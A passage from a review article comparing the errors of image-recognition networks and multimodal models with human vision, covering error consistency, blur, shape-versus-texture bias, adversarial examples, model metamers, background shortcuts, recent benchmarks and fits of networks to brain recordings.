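If this is right, two different networks trained on the same images should share more errors than two copies of one network trained on different images. Flexible networks should also agree with each other more than with a network that cannot learn some of the shortcuts. The team tested both predictions by comparing ResNet-50 with four other networks. One was a second ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, in which each photograph has the texture of a painting. Another was BagNet-9, which can use only small patches of an image. The table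 gives κ between each network and ResNet-50.

| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Painting textures | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Cue-conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a different CNN | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| ViT-S, a vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

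Both predictions held on all five sets, though one held only narrowly for the silhouettes and the other only narrowly for the cue-conflict images. Training on different images probably also changed the second ResNet-50's accuracy, which could account for part of its low κ. Even so, the results suggest that a network's training images affect its errors at least as much as its architecture does. This would help explain why some networks trained on much larger and more varied datasets made more human-like errors.

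### How certain the ranking is

The 2021 study reported κ without margins of error. Klein and colleagues calculated them in 2025 by bootstrapping the whole benchmark 10,000 times. The gap between people and models remained clear, but many of the differences between models did not. Every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so BiT-M's lead over SWSL, for example, may be due to chance.

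The ranking as a whole was fairly stable. Its Kendall's τ with the bootstrapped rankings averaged 0.88, which means that about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. The benchmark can separate strong models from weak ones but not models with similar scores. The uncertainty can be much greater for any single distortion. Klein and colleagues' method resamples images but not people, so it does not account for the chance that the four people who saw a given set were unusual.

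They found the same problem in Brain-Score, which publicly ranks models by their resemblance to the brain and uses some of the same human answers. CLIP again came first for error consistency, but any of the top ten could have been second.

Klein and colleagues also point out that differences in accuracy widen the gap between people and models. CLIP matches people's accuracy on average, but it may be much more accurate than they are on one distortion and much less accurate on another, and each difference lowers its score. Some of the gap therefore reflects which distortions a model handles well rather than which individual images it misses.

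### Generative classifiers and the effect of blur

In 2023 Imagen, a Google program that generates pictures from text, set a new record on the benchmark. Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos used it as a classifier and reported a κ of 0.31. They also found that it almost always classified images by shape rather than texture. They suggested that the cause might be its generative training, or the noise that this kind of training adds to images.

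Most image classifiers are discriminative, meaning that they learn to tell categories apart and can ignore anything in a picture that does not help. A generative model such as Imagen learns to produce whole images, and it can classify a photograph by finding the description that fits it best. Some theories of human vision propose that the brain also uses a model of what the world looks like to interpret signals from the eye. If generative training had made Imagen's errors more human-like, that would have given those theories some support.

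Wolff and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that the result came from shrinking the images. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels, while the benchmark normally gives models 224 × 224. Shrinking removes fine detail, just as blurring does. To test whether this was enough to explain the result, they changed only the images given to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a discriminative vision-language model.

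| Observer | κ with people | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 and enlarged again | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, images passed through a learned filter | 0.38 | 73% |
| People | 0.43 | 72% |

Shrinking the images to the size Imagen uses made OpenCLIP's errors more human-like than Imagen's. Blurring the images closed more than half of OpenCLIP's gap to people in error consistency (κ), but blurring them beyond a certain point lowered κ again. Nearly all the other models tested, including ordinary CNNs, also made more human-like errors on blurred images.

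At the same image size, the discriminative model did better than Imagen, so Imagen's score no longer gives any particular support to generative theories of vision. The comparison doesn't rule out an effect of generative training, because Wolff and colleagues had no version of Imagen that took full-size images, and the two models differ in more than their training objectives.

Blurring also reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human average, which raises the highest κ it could reach. But the loss of accuracy could not have produced the gain by itself. Suppose that, in a single test, a model with 78% accuracy has a κ of 0.28 with a person who has 72% accuracy. If the model began to fail at random on images it used to get right, until its accuracy was also 72%, κ would fall to about 0.24. For κ to rise, the model's answers have to change in a way that tracks which images people find hard.

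Wolff and colleagues think blur works because it leaves the model with roughly the detail that people had. The eye's optics blur the image slightly, and people are poor at seeing fine detail in a brief glimpse. Vision scientists describe this with the contrast sensitivity function, which records how faint stripes of different widths can be before a person stops seeing them. Using measurements published in 1979, the team calculated the function for a 200-millisecond glimpse. It resembled a blur of about 2.5 pixels, the strength that had given the κ of 0.37. Filtering the images with the function itself gave a κ of 0.365.

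That last result is the best evidence for their explanation, because the filter came from separate experiments with moving and flickering stripes and nobody had adjusted it to fit the benchmark. The learned filter is weaker evidence, because it had 12,544 parameters and the team fitted and scored it on the same set of fewer than 12,000 images. They used it mainly to see what the best filter would look like, and it too removed mostly fine detail.

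The team also used a formula derived by OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro to calculate the highest average κ that any model could reach with the benchmark's participants. That maximum is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. It is well above the 0.43 between people because one set of answers can be a compromise between people who disagree.

### Whether a blurred model shares a human strategy

OpenCLIP's weights were the same with and without blurring, so the change in κ came entirely from the input. There are two ways to interpret this change.

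One possibility is that the model and people were always more alike than their errors suggested, and the original test had given the model detail that people could not see. This would be like the case of the two strawberry pickers, and it would be the kind of early difference that a reviewer of the 2020 paper had in mind.

Blur also stops the model from using the features it prefers. On cue-conflict images, OpenCLIP chose shape over texture 60% of the time with the original images and 96% of the time, the same as people, with blurred ones. But a person who sees elephant skin on a cat's shape and still answers "cat" is doing something different from a model that answers "cat" because blur has removed the skin's texture. The participants could probably still make out coarse textures in 200 milliseconds, though not the finest detail.

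Longer viewing times could help decide between these interpretations. If the first is right, people who have time to see the detail should make errors more like those of the model without blur. Wolff and colleagues expected this experiment to be hard to interpret, so they did not run it. With more time, people make fewer errors, a larger share of those errors are lapses of attention or slips of the hand, and people move their eyes around the image.

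For now, the blurred model is better evidence that models and people share errors than that they share a strategy. It shows that some of the earlier gap had a cause that has little to do with how people or networks combine features into objects. The closer match to human errors also seems to require removing detail at test time. CNNs that other researchers had trained on blurred images stayed below a κ of 0.2 on the benchmark, though they were also weaker models than OpenCLIP.

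Wolff and colleagues claim more generally that a machine with superhuman accuracy must use features that people do not use. But it could use the same features more reliably, without lapses of attention or the limits of a short glimpse.

### Mild and severe distortions

The benchmark's overall score averages over distortions of very different difficulty. Xu and colleagues (2026) instead used 14 of the 17 image sets, grouped the distortions by how much they reduced human performance, and compared 31 models with people within each group.

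The strength settings of different distortions have no common scale, since a blur setting of 5 and a contrast setting of 5 have nothing to do with each other. Xu and colleagues therefore converted people's accuracy a into log-odds, ln(a / (1 − a)), and calculated

score = (mean log-odds on distorted images − mean log-odds on undistorted images) / SD

where SD is the standard deviation of the results on undistorted images. The undistorted images had a mean of about 2.14, equivalent to 89% accuracy, and a standard deviation of about 0.28. A distortion that reduces accuracy to 70%, or log-odds of 0.85, therefore scores about −4.6. A statistical clustering method divided the scores into four groups: little or no distortion, mild distortion, severe distortion, and distortion so extreme that people could only guess. The team left the last group out of its comparison of models.

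Xu and colleagues ranked models by combining κ with misclassification agreement (whether two observers give the same wrong answer), relative to the agreement between people. On mildly distorted images, CNNs and vision-language models both ranked significantly above transformers, which had a higher κ than CNNs only when the images were blurred. These results support the paper's abstract, but in the introduction, they say that transformers matched people better than CNNs did on these images. On severely distorted images, transformers and vision-language models ranked above CNNs, whose κ with people fell almost to zero for strong blur and strong noise. No model came close to the human level overall.

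The researchers suggest that CNNs rely on fine texture, which often survives a mild distortion but not a severe one. On mildly distorted images, texture and shape usually indicate the same object, so a CNN can agree with people while using different features. People may also use some texture when they can see it.

Unequal accuracy may also be part of the explanation. Grouping images by human difficulty makes human accuracy similar across distortions, but not model accuracy. Transformers were usually more accurate than CNNs on clear images, so they may have been further above human accuracy on mildly distorted ones. Severe blur pushed CNNs far below human accuracy. Either gap lowers κ. But CNNs also rarely gave the same wrong answers as people on severely distorted images, and the limit that unequal accuracy puts on κ does not apply to that measure.

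The comparison also does not isolate the effect of network design. EfficientNet, one of the nine models in the transformer group, is a CNN, and it had trained on more images than the others. Some of the vision-language models use CNNs to process images, and these matched people better on mild distortions than on severe ones, as the ordinary CNNs did.

### General-purpose models on 80 silhouettes

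Athreya and Malladi tested newer models, including 23 commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 80 of the silhouettes from the 2020 study. The commercial models received each silhouette with a list of the 16 categories and answered in words. Of the 45 models tested, 34 were more accurate than the ten people, who averaged 71.9%. Four of those 34 reached the human ceiling, a κ of 0.489: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Pro. The other 30 fell below it, with a median κ of 0.38.

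These models' κ could have been higher despite their greater accuracy. GPT-5.4 Pro was the most accurate of all 45 models, yet its κ with a person of average accuracy could have been as high as 0.62. (The limit is somewhat lower for a comparison with ten people who disagree with one another.) Four other models each got 63 of the 80 silhouettes right, but their κ ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, so κ depends on more than accuracy.

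However, higher accuracy makes a high κ less likely. Suppose a hypothetical observer agrees with people as well as a typical person does, with an accuracy of 71.9% and a κ of 0.489. If this observer then got a random selection of its missed silhouettes right, κ would fall even though its remaining errors were as human-like as before. The last column of the table shows the resulting κ at each model's accuracy.

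| Model | Accuracy | κ with people | Highest possible κ with an average person | κ of a typical person after random corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
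| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 76.2% | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.43 |

The 30 models that fell short had a median accuracy of 80%. At that accuracy, the imagined observer's κ would be 0.38, the same as the models' median. The difference in accuracy between models and people could therefore explain the whole shortfall of a typical model in this group, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. It cannot explain the shortfalls of ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16, which were only slightly more accurate than people but shared far fewer of their errors. This comparison assumes that the observer's corrections are random. An observer who improved first on the silhouettes that most people recognise would keep a higher κ.

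All these values are imprecise because they come from only 80 images. Klein and colleagues' simulations imply a 95% interval more than 0.4 wide for two observers, though comparing a model with ten people narrows it somewhat. The four leaders' scores are also probably too high, because they are the highest of 45 noisy results. GPT-5.4 Pro passed the ceiling by 0.004, and Athreya and Malladi left six silhouettes out of its score because it gave no usable answer for them. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, the successors of Opus 4.6, had a κ of only 0.33 and 0.39, but the sample is too small to show whether the decline is real. The finding that 34 models were more accurate than people is also uncertain for most of them, since only about a dozen have a 95% interval entirely above 71.9%.

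Athreya and Malladi describe the leading models' result as parity with people, but the silhouettes and the human answers have been public since 2019, so some models may have trained on them. People also saw each silhouette for 200 milliseconds, while some of the commercial models could reason at length before answering. Silhouettes were also one of the five image sets on which more accurate models had already made more human-like errors in 2021. Athreya and Malladi did not test the commercial models on any of the twelve sets where greater accuracy had not made errors more human-like.

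## Recognition failures that people do not share

Error consistency (κ) does not show why a model fails on an image. To find a cause, researchers change one thing about the image, such as its surface texture, and compare how the answers of models and people change. Some of the failures they have found are mistakes a person might also make, such as answering "wolf" for a husky, but others are stranger. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) showed the CNN VGG-19 a photograph of a glass goose, and its first answer was "web site". Accuracy counts each of these answers as one error, but an answer like "web site" is much better evidence that a model does not recognise things as people do.

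### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made the cue-conflict images that most later studies reuse. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories.
2. They collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For animals these were patches of skin or fur. For manufactured things they were often many copies of the object side by side, such as rows of bottles.
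3. They kept only pictures that four CNNs all classified correctly, so that a later failure could not come from an unfamiliar object or texture.
4. They combined the pictures in pairs by style transfer, in which a program adjusts an image until its layout matches one picture and its fine patterns match another.

This produced 1,280 images. Ten people classified them after reading that there was no right or wrong answer. Geirhos and colleagues then calculated each observer's shape bias, leaving out answers that matched neither cue:

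shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. AlexNet, the least accurate of the four CNNs on ImageNet, came closest to people.

A network can do well on ImageNet without using overall shape. BagNet-9, which uses only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, reached a top-5 accuracy of 70.0%. To test whether CNNs could learn to use shape, Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a set of photographs given the textures of paintings. Its shape bias rose to 81%, so the preference for texture came from the training images and not from the network's design. However, its top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. A network trained on both sets and then fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 76.7%.

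Wolff and colleagues point out that shape bias ignores accuracy. A model that answers two images in a hundred by shape and gives answers that match neither shape nor texture for the other 98 has a shape bias of 100%, while a person who answers 80 by shape and 10 by texture has a shape bias of 89%. This does not seem to have distorted the comparison between people and ResNet-50. Dividing the share of images each answered by shape (about 78% for people and 18% for ResNet-50) by their shape bias suggests that both matched one of the two cues on roughly 81% of the images and neither cue on about a fifth. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that many of the images seemed hard for people and networks alike.

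Baker and colleagues tested a simpler conflict between shape and texture, and found weaker evidence that networks classify by texture. They filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of another object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. VGG-19's top answer matched the shape on 5 images, the texture on 4 and neither on 31. For an aeroplane covered in otter fur, its top three answers were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook". VGG-19 was choosing from 1,000 classes instead of 16, so it had many more ways to miss both cues. It gave the texture's label a higher probability than the shape's on only 23 of the 40 images. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, describes the networks as classifying such images by texture, which is more than these counts support.

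Baker and colleagues then tested whether the network was using pieces of outline. They took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised, including a camel and a violin, and rearranged their parts. VGG-19 still had the right class among its top five answers for five of the six. Given one second, ten people identified 97% of the intact silhouettes but only 23% of the rearranged ones, which rose to 37% with unlimited time. When the original outlines were given a sawtooth edge instead, VGG-19 failed, while people had no difficulty. Baker and colleagues conclude that the network responds to short stretches of contour, such as the curve of a handle, but not to how they fit together. However, they used only six silhouettes and tested only one network on them.

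In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and use it to reject the 2018 claim. They make three criticisms of the cue-conflict experiment. The texture in the images also carries colour and bits of outline. It covers the background too, so the images contain more evidence for the texture's category than for the shape's. And people answered by clicking on a silhouette icon for each category, which may have steered them towards shape.

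They also argue that a conflict shows which cue an observer favors, but not how much the observer needs each cue in an ordinary photograph. To measure need, they weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs and recorded how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the squares. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts. They reduced texture by smoothing fine detail with a filter that keeps edges sharp. Twenty people took part, this time choosing from written category names. The table gives each observer's accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of its accuracy on the originals.

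| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP (vision-language model) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The 6 × 6 shuffle leaves most of the texture in place, so a network that relied on texture alone should have kept most of its accuracy. But the basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy, which is good evidence against the simplest version of the texture claim. The evidence from smoothing is weaker because the filter removed only about half of the texture, by Burgert and colleagues' measurements. Shuffling also adds straight edges between the squares, and some modern training methods hide parts of images, which may have prepared networks for this test.

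The dispute is partly about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted "local textures" with "global object shapes", and their textures included whole bottles. Burgert and colleagues would call many of the same patterns local shape. Whichever term is used, the older CNNs depended on small pieces of the image in a way that people do not. People can use such pieces too, and they kept 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled photographs. But they could name few of Baker and colleagues' rearranged silhouettes, presumably because silhouettes lack the fur, feathers and colour that remain in a shuffled photograph.

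Newer models differ less from people in this respect. CLIP stayed within about three points of people in every column of the table, and blurring the images is enough to give OpenCLIP a human level of shape bias. Many general-purpose models also beat people in Athreya and Malladi's test with silhouettes, which have no texture.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image designed to make a model answer wrongly. In the best-known kind, a program alters the pixels in a way that people can hardly see but that changes the model's answer, for instance from "panda" to "gibbon". Another kind, the fooling image, looks like an abstract pattern or television static, but a network confidently classifies it as a familiar object such as a robin.

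One view is that these are glitches, with no connection to how a network recognises ordinary photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue instead that networks use real patterns that people cannot see. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is

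useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero

robustly useful if the average of min y · f(x + δ) is above zero

where the minimum is over every small change δ that an attacker may make. Suppose that y · f(x) is 1 for both the shape of an animal's ears and a faint pattern in its fur. If an attacker can lower the value for the ears by 0.2, they still count towards the right class, at 0.8. If the attacker can lower the value for the pattern by 3, it now counts towards the wrong class, at −2. The pattern is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both, because it rewards anything that predicts the label.

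To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on labels that looked wrong:

1. They took an image, for example of a dog, and picked another class at random, such as "cat".
2. They changed the image very slightly, until a standard network classified it as a cat. People would still see a dog.
3. They stored the altered image with the label "cat", and did the same for the rest of the training set.
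4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

In a harder version, every image of a class got the same wrong label instead of a random one, so all dogs became "cat". A network that learned from what people can see would then call real dogs cats. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

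| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, same wrong label for a whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks beat the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10, so they must have learned something from the tiny changes that also helps with real photographs. A network can therefore get some answers right by using patterns that no person uses, and those answers count fully toward its accuracy score. Different networks probably learn many of the same patterns, which would explain why an image designed to fool one often fools others.

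The experiment does not prove that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues mention that another researcher had constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a single trained network.

Researchers also disagree about how foreign the patterns are to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), a rebuttal of Ilyas and colleagues, describes them as noise that means nothing to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are small patterns linked to larger ones that people do recognise, and that they look meaningless only in isolation. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use these patterns to sort objects if they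 could see them. If they would, some of the difference between networks and people comes from what they can see, as with the fine detail that blurring removes.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, questioned whether the networks' answers are so alien to people. They showed people adversarial images and asked them to guess what the machine had answered. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 fooling images, each with AlexNet's label and a label drawn at random from those of the other images. The participants chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Zhou and Firestone also reported that about 90% of people agreed with the network more often than chance when they had to choose from all 48 labels.

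In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied that this last figure exaggerates the agreement. A person who matched the network on 2 of the 48 images counted as agreeing, and even blindfolded people would have shown 45% agreement by this method. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead. None of the 335 people in these two experiments matched the network on half of the images.

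| What people chose between | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The network's label and a random one | 74% | 50% |
| The network's first and second choices | 62% | 50% |
| All 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Eight images of static, for a given label | 29% | 12.5% |
| Nine digits, for an altered handwritten digit | 16% | 11% |
| Two labels, for a photograph altered in one corner | 73% | 50% |

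People's agreement with the network varied by image. A few images looked like the object the network had named, such as a chain-link fence, but for 21 of the 48, agreement was at or below chance. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were often using a broad resemblance to rule out unlikely labels. One image showed a bright orange curve, which AlexNet called a volcano. "Volcano" is a sensible guess when the alternatives are random, so the researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" instead. For ten images tested this way, agreement fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5%, where chance was 25%.

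The researchers picked the rival labels by judgement to make the task hard, so 28.5% is not a typical level of agreement. But people could not tell which of the four labels the network had chosen, even though the network was more than 99% confident of its answer and had all the rivals among its 1,000 classes.

People can also guess a machine's answer without agreeing with it. A person may work out that a network labels an altered photograph of a daisy as a jaguar and still see a daisy. When Zhou and Firestone asked "What is this?" in one version of their experiment and offered the 48 labels, people gave the network's answer for 10% of the images. That is five times the chance rate, so the network's answers were not arbitrary, but they were rarely the ones people would give.

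These experiments used fooling images and digits made for CNNs that are now many years old. The results are evidence of how those networks differed from people, but they don't show how easily someone could fool a multimodal model of 2026.

### Model metamers

A model metamer is an image that produces the same response in a network as a natural image, although people see no resemblance between the two. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, where two images look the same to people but produce different responses in the network. The term "metamer" comes from colour research, where it refers to physically different lights that look identical.

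In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues made model metamers for networks that recognise images or sounds. They recorded a network's activity in one layer for a natural image, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activity in that layer. The network classified both images the same way. People usually could not recognise metamers matched in the later layers. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, which means that much of what each network ignored was specific to that network. People recognised metamers more often when they came from networks trained to resist adversarial examples.

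Ilyas and colleagues had already used nearly the same procedure for another purpose. They started from an unrelated photograph instead of noise, and adjusted it until it produced the same activity as a target image in the network's last layer before the output. With a standard network, the result still looked more like the unrelated photograph than the target. New networks trained on such images nevertheless classified ordinary photographs well. The standard network's activity in that layer therefore held enough information to classify an image correctly, but not the information people would need to see the object.

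Metamers reveal a difference that neither accuracy nor κ on natural images can detect, because the network may label every natural image as a person would. Researchers cannot yet run the reverse test, which would adjust an image until it matches another throughout a person's visual system and then check whether a network recognises it, so people may have strange metamers of their own. The method also requires access to a network's internal activity, which companies do not give outside researchers for their leading commercial models. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) still lists metamers among the aspects of human perception that are difficult to model without special measures.

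### Backgrounds and watermarks

People also use an object's surroundings to recognise it, as when they identify a mostly hidden quill from the hand that holds it. Relying on surroundings becomes a failure when it produces an answer that contradicts what is plainly visible, or names an object that is not there. Baker and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhu, Xie and Yuille, who removed the object from each image and found that networks still named it more often than chance. A person could sometimes do this too, but would probably describe it as a guess. ViT-3B, a much more accurate model, also relied on surroundings when it labelled a desk without a computer "desktop computer".

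Linsley and colleagues report that as networks became more accurate, they came to rely on background textures, overall image statistics and printed labels. Their examples include a vision transformer that responds to watermarks and backgrounds that people consider unimportant. Such shortcuts can raise a benchmark score. Suppose 30% of the photographs in one class come from a shop that stamps its name on them, and no other class has the stamp. A network that detects the stamp can classify these photographs correctly without using any features of the product. The stamp also helps on ImageNet's validation images, because they came from the same kind of web search as the training images. It does not help with a photograph of the same product in someone's kitchen, and it may lead to a wrong answer when it appears on the shop's photographs of other products.

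The evidence is less complete on how much ImageNet accuracy depends on cues such as backgrounds and watermarks. Linsley and colleagues mapped the pixels to which a network's answer is most sensitive. A bright patch over a watermark shows that the network responds to the watermark, but not how many correct answers depend on it. To measure that, researchers would have to remove the watermarks, or add them to other pictures, and count the answers that change. The drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 does not measure this dependence either, because that set probably contains similar backgrounds and watermarks.

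Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, tested more directly which parts of an image matter, using models as recent as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. They covered about a third of each image at a time, in three positions, and measured how much the descriptions given by models and by people changed. They recorded a "spatial dependence error" when the regions that most affected a model's description matched people's much less well than people's matched one another's. This was the only type of error that remained common in the newest models.

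Each comparison uses only three measurements per image, one for each position of the mask, so the correlation can be high or low by chance. The finding is therefore more convincing as an average over the 200 images than for any single image. It also does not show that the models used the wrong regions, since a person and a model may both describe a fire correctly, one from the flames and the other from the people running away.

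### Multimodal models in 2026

Apart from these spatial differences, Murlidaran and Eckstein found that the older kinds of failure had nearly disappeared. They tested nine vision-language models released between 2017 and 2025 on 100 everyday photographs and 100 film frames of complicated social situations. Twenty people described each image, and other people voted for the best description. The researchers scored each model by how similar its description was in meaning to the winning one.

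The 2017 model missed a flashlight, called a doorway a mirror and mentioned a frisbee that was not in the picture. On the film frames, it and three other early models scored below the lowest-ranked human descriptions. The five newer models, from GPT-4 onwards, scored close to the highest-ranked human descriptions. They rarely missed, misnamed or invented an object, though a version of Gemini, for example, mislabelled a wall lamp as a second gun. The newer models did equally well on 100 other images that had never been online, so they had not simply memorised the film frames.

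In November, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported a less favourable result in *HumanSightBench*. They collected 2,876 questions that people can answer by looking, with tasks that include reading text, following a line through a tangle, judging where a character is looking, and counting. They kept a question only if three adults answered it correctly within 60 seconds and it could not be answered without the picture. They gave eight models three attempts at each question and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right.

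| Model | All questions | Counting | Following lines | Reading charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.6% | 27.5% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 63.9% | 22.9% | 80.0% | 67.4% |
| Seed-Evolving | 58.4% | 26.0% | 68.0% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.2% | 10.7% | 28.0% | 55.8% |
| GLM-4.6V | 24.0% | 4.6% | 44.0% | 20.6% |

Even the best model failed three times in a row on about a third of the questions. It answered the other two-thirds or so correctly at least once, so its accuracy on a single attempt must be lower than that, unless it always repeats its successes.

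After checking the questions with people, Su and colleagues also removed those that models already answered reliably, so GPT-6 Astra's score does not mean that it fails on a third of the things people find easy to see. They do not report how many questions they removed this way. If they had begun with 10,000 and removed 7,000, a model that solved those 7,000 and 65% of the remaining 3,000 would have solved almost 90% of the original set. The selection explains much of the contrast with Murlidaran and Eckstein's results, which came from a sample of scenes rather than from questions selected to be hard for models.

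*HumanSightBench* also provides little evidence about naming objects, the task ImageNet tests, because 71% of it involves reading text, shapes and charts. It has no overall human score either. All three reviewers had to answer every question correctly, so people would do well on it almost by definition, but nobody has tested a new group. The reviewers could also zoom in on the original pictures, while some of the models received resized ones.

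The published examples give some idea of whether people might make the same mistakes as the models. The last column of the table is a judgement, because Su and colleagues did not publish any wrong answers from people.

| Question | Right answer | GPT-6 Astra's three answers | Could a person make this mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the speech bubble say? | "cirto" | "Grito", "Grito", "Grito" | Easily, when reading fast |
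| Which animal do the zigzag stripes hide? | Panda | Cat, cat, tiger | Perhaps, at first glance |
| Where is the fox looking? | Left | At the observer, three times | Perhaps, at first glance |
| How many rings match this one's colour? | 106 | 56, 78, 121 | Yes, but probably not by so much |

"Grito" is Spanish for "shout", and people proofreading a text also sometimes see a familiar word in place of the letters on the page. The other three models whose answers Su and colleagues show made the same mistake. In the first three rows, GPT-6 Astra was wrong where careful people were right, but its answers are understandable, unlike VGG-19's "chain" for a glass fox or "can opener" for a glass polar bear.

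The ring question is harder to interpret. It has 106 matching rings, so many people would probably get it slightly wrong, and it is surprising that it passed Su and colleagues' rules, which exclude questions that need extensive counting. But a person who counts twice usually gets two similar totals, whereas GPT-6 Astra's highest answer was more than double its lowest. The four models' answers ranged from 16 to 171. Su and colleagues describe the models as counting by imagined coordinates, but caution that the written reasoning does not establish what caused the errors.

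Four examples chosen by the researchers cannot show how common each kind of mistake is. To find out, researchers would need people to make mistakes on the same pictures, for instance after a brief glimpse, and then compare their wrong answers directly with the models'. Xu and colleagues made this comparison using distorted photographs and an earlier group of models.

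## Whether more accurate models match brains and human judgements better

Error comparisons use only a model's answers. Neuroscientists can also compare a network's internal activity with brain recordings, and for some years such comparisons suggested that more accurate networks resembled the visual system more closely. In 2014 Yamins and colleagues reported that the better a network classified objects, the better it predicted the activity of neurons in inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of object vision in monkeys and people. *STSBench*, which introduces a dataset of monkey recordings, recounts that later work also found that the order of a CNN's layers matches the order of visual areas in the brain. Early layers best predict V1, the first visual area of the cortex, while later layers best predict V4 and IT.

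These results supported a theory that the visual cortex evolved to recognise objects. They also raised the hope that, if training on classification made networks more brain-like, engineers competing on ImageNet would produce better models of the brain as a by-product. Linsley and colleagues describe this hope in their 2025 paper.

### How researchers fit a network to neurons

A single unit in a network rarely behaves like a single neuron, so researchers look for a weighted sum of many units that does. The usual procedure comes from the Brain-Score ranking. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, apply it to IT cortex as follows:

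1. They take recordings from 168 electrodes in the IT cortex of monkeys that saw 2,560 images.
2. They show the network the same images and store the activity of one layer.
3. On 90% of the images, they fit a linear map from the layer to each electrode.
4. They use the map to predict the responses to the other 10%, and calculate the correlation between predicted and real responses. They do this ten times.
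5. They divide the result by the highest score that the noise in the recordings allows.

The linear map has the form

predicted response = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the activities of the layer's units, and the fit determines the weights w and the constant b. A layer may have many thousands of units, so the map could reproduce almost any set of responses it was fitted to. The test on new images guards against this.

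The resulting score, often called neural alignment, depends on the recordings as well as the network. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) found that the score rises steadily with the number of images used to fit the map. Their linear maps averaged 0.80 on one set of monkey recordings but 0.25 on a set of human EEG recordings, which are made with electrodes on the scalp. A score of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which dataset it came from.

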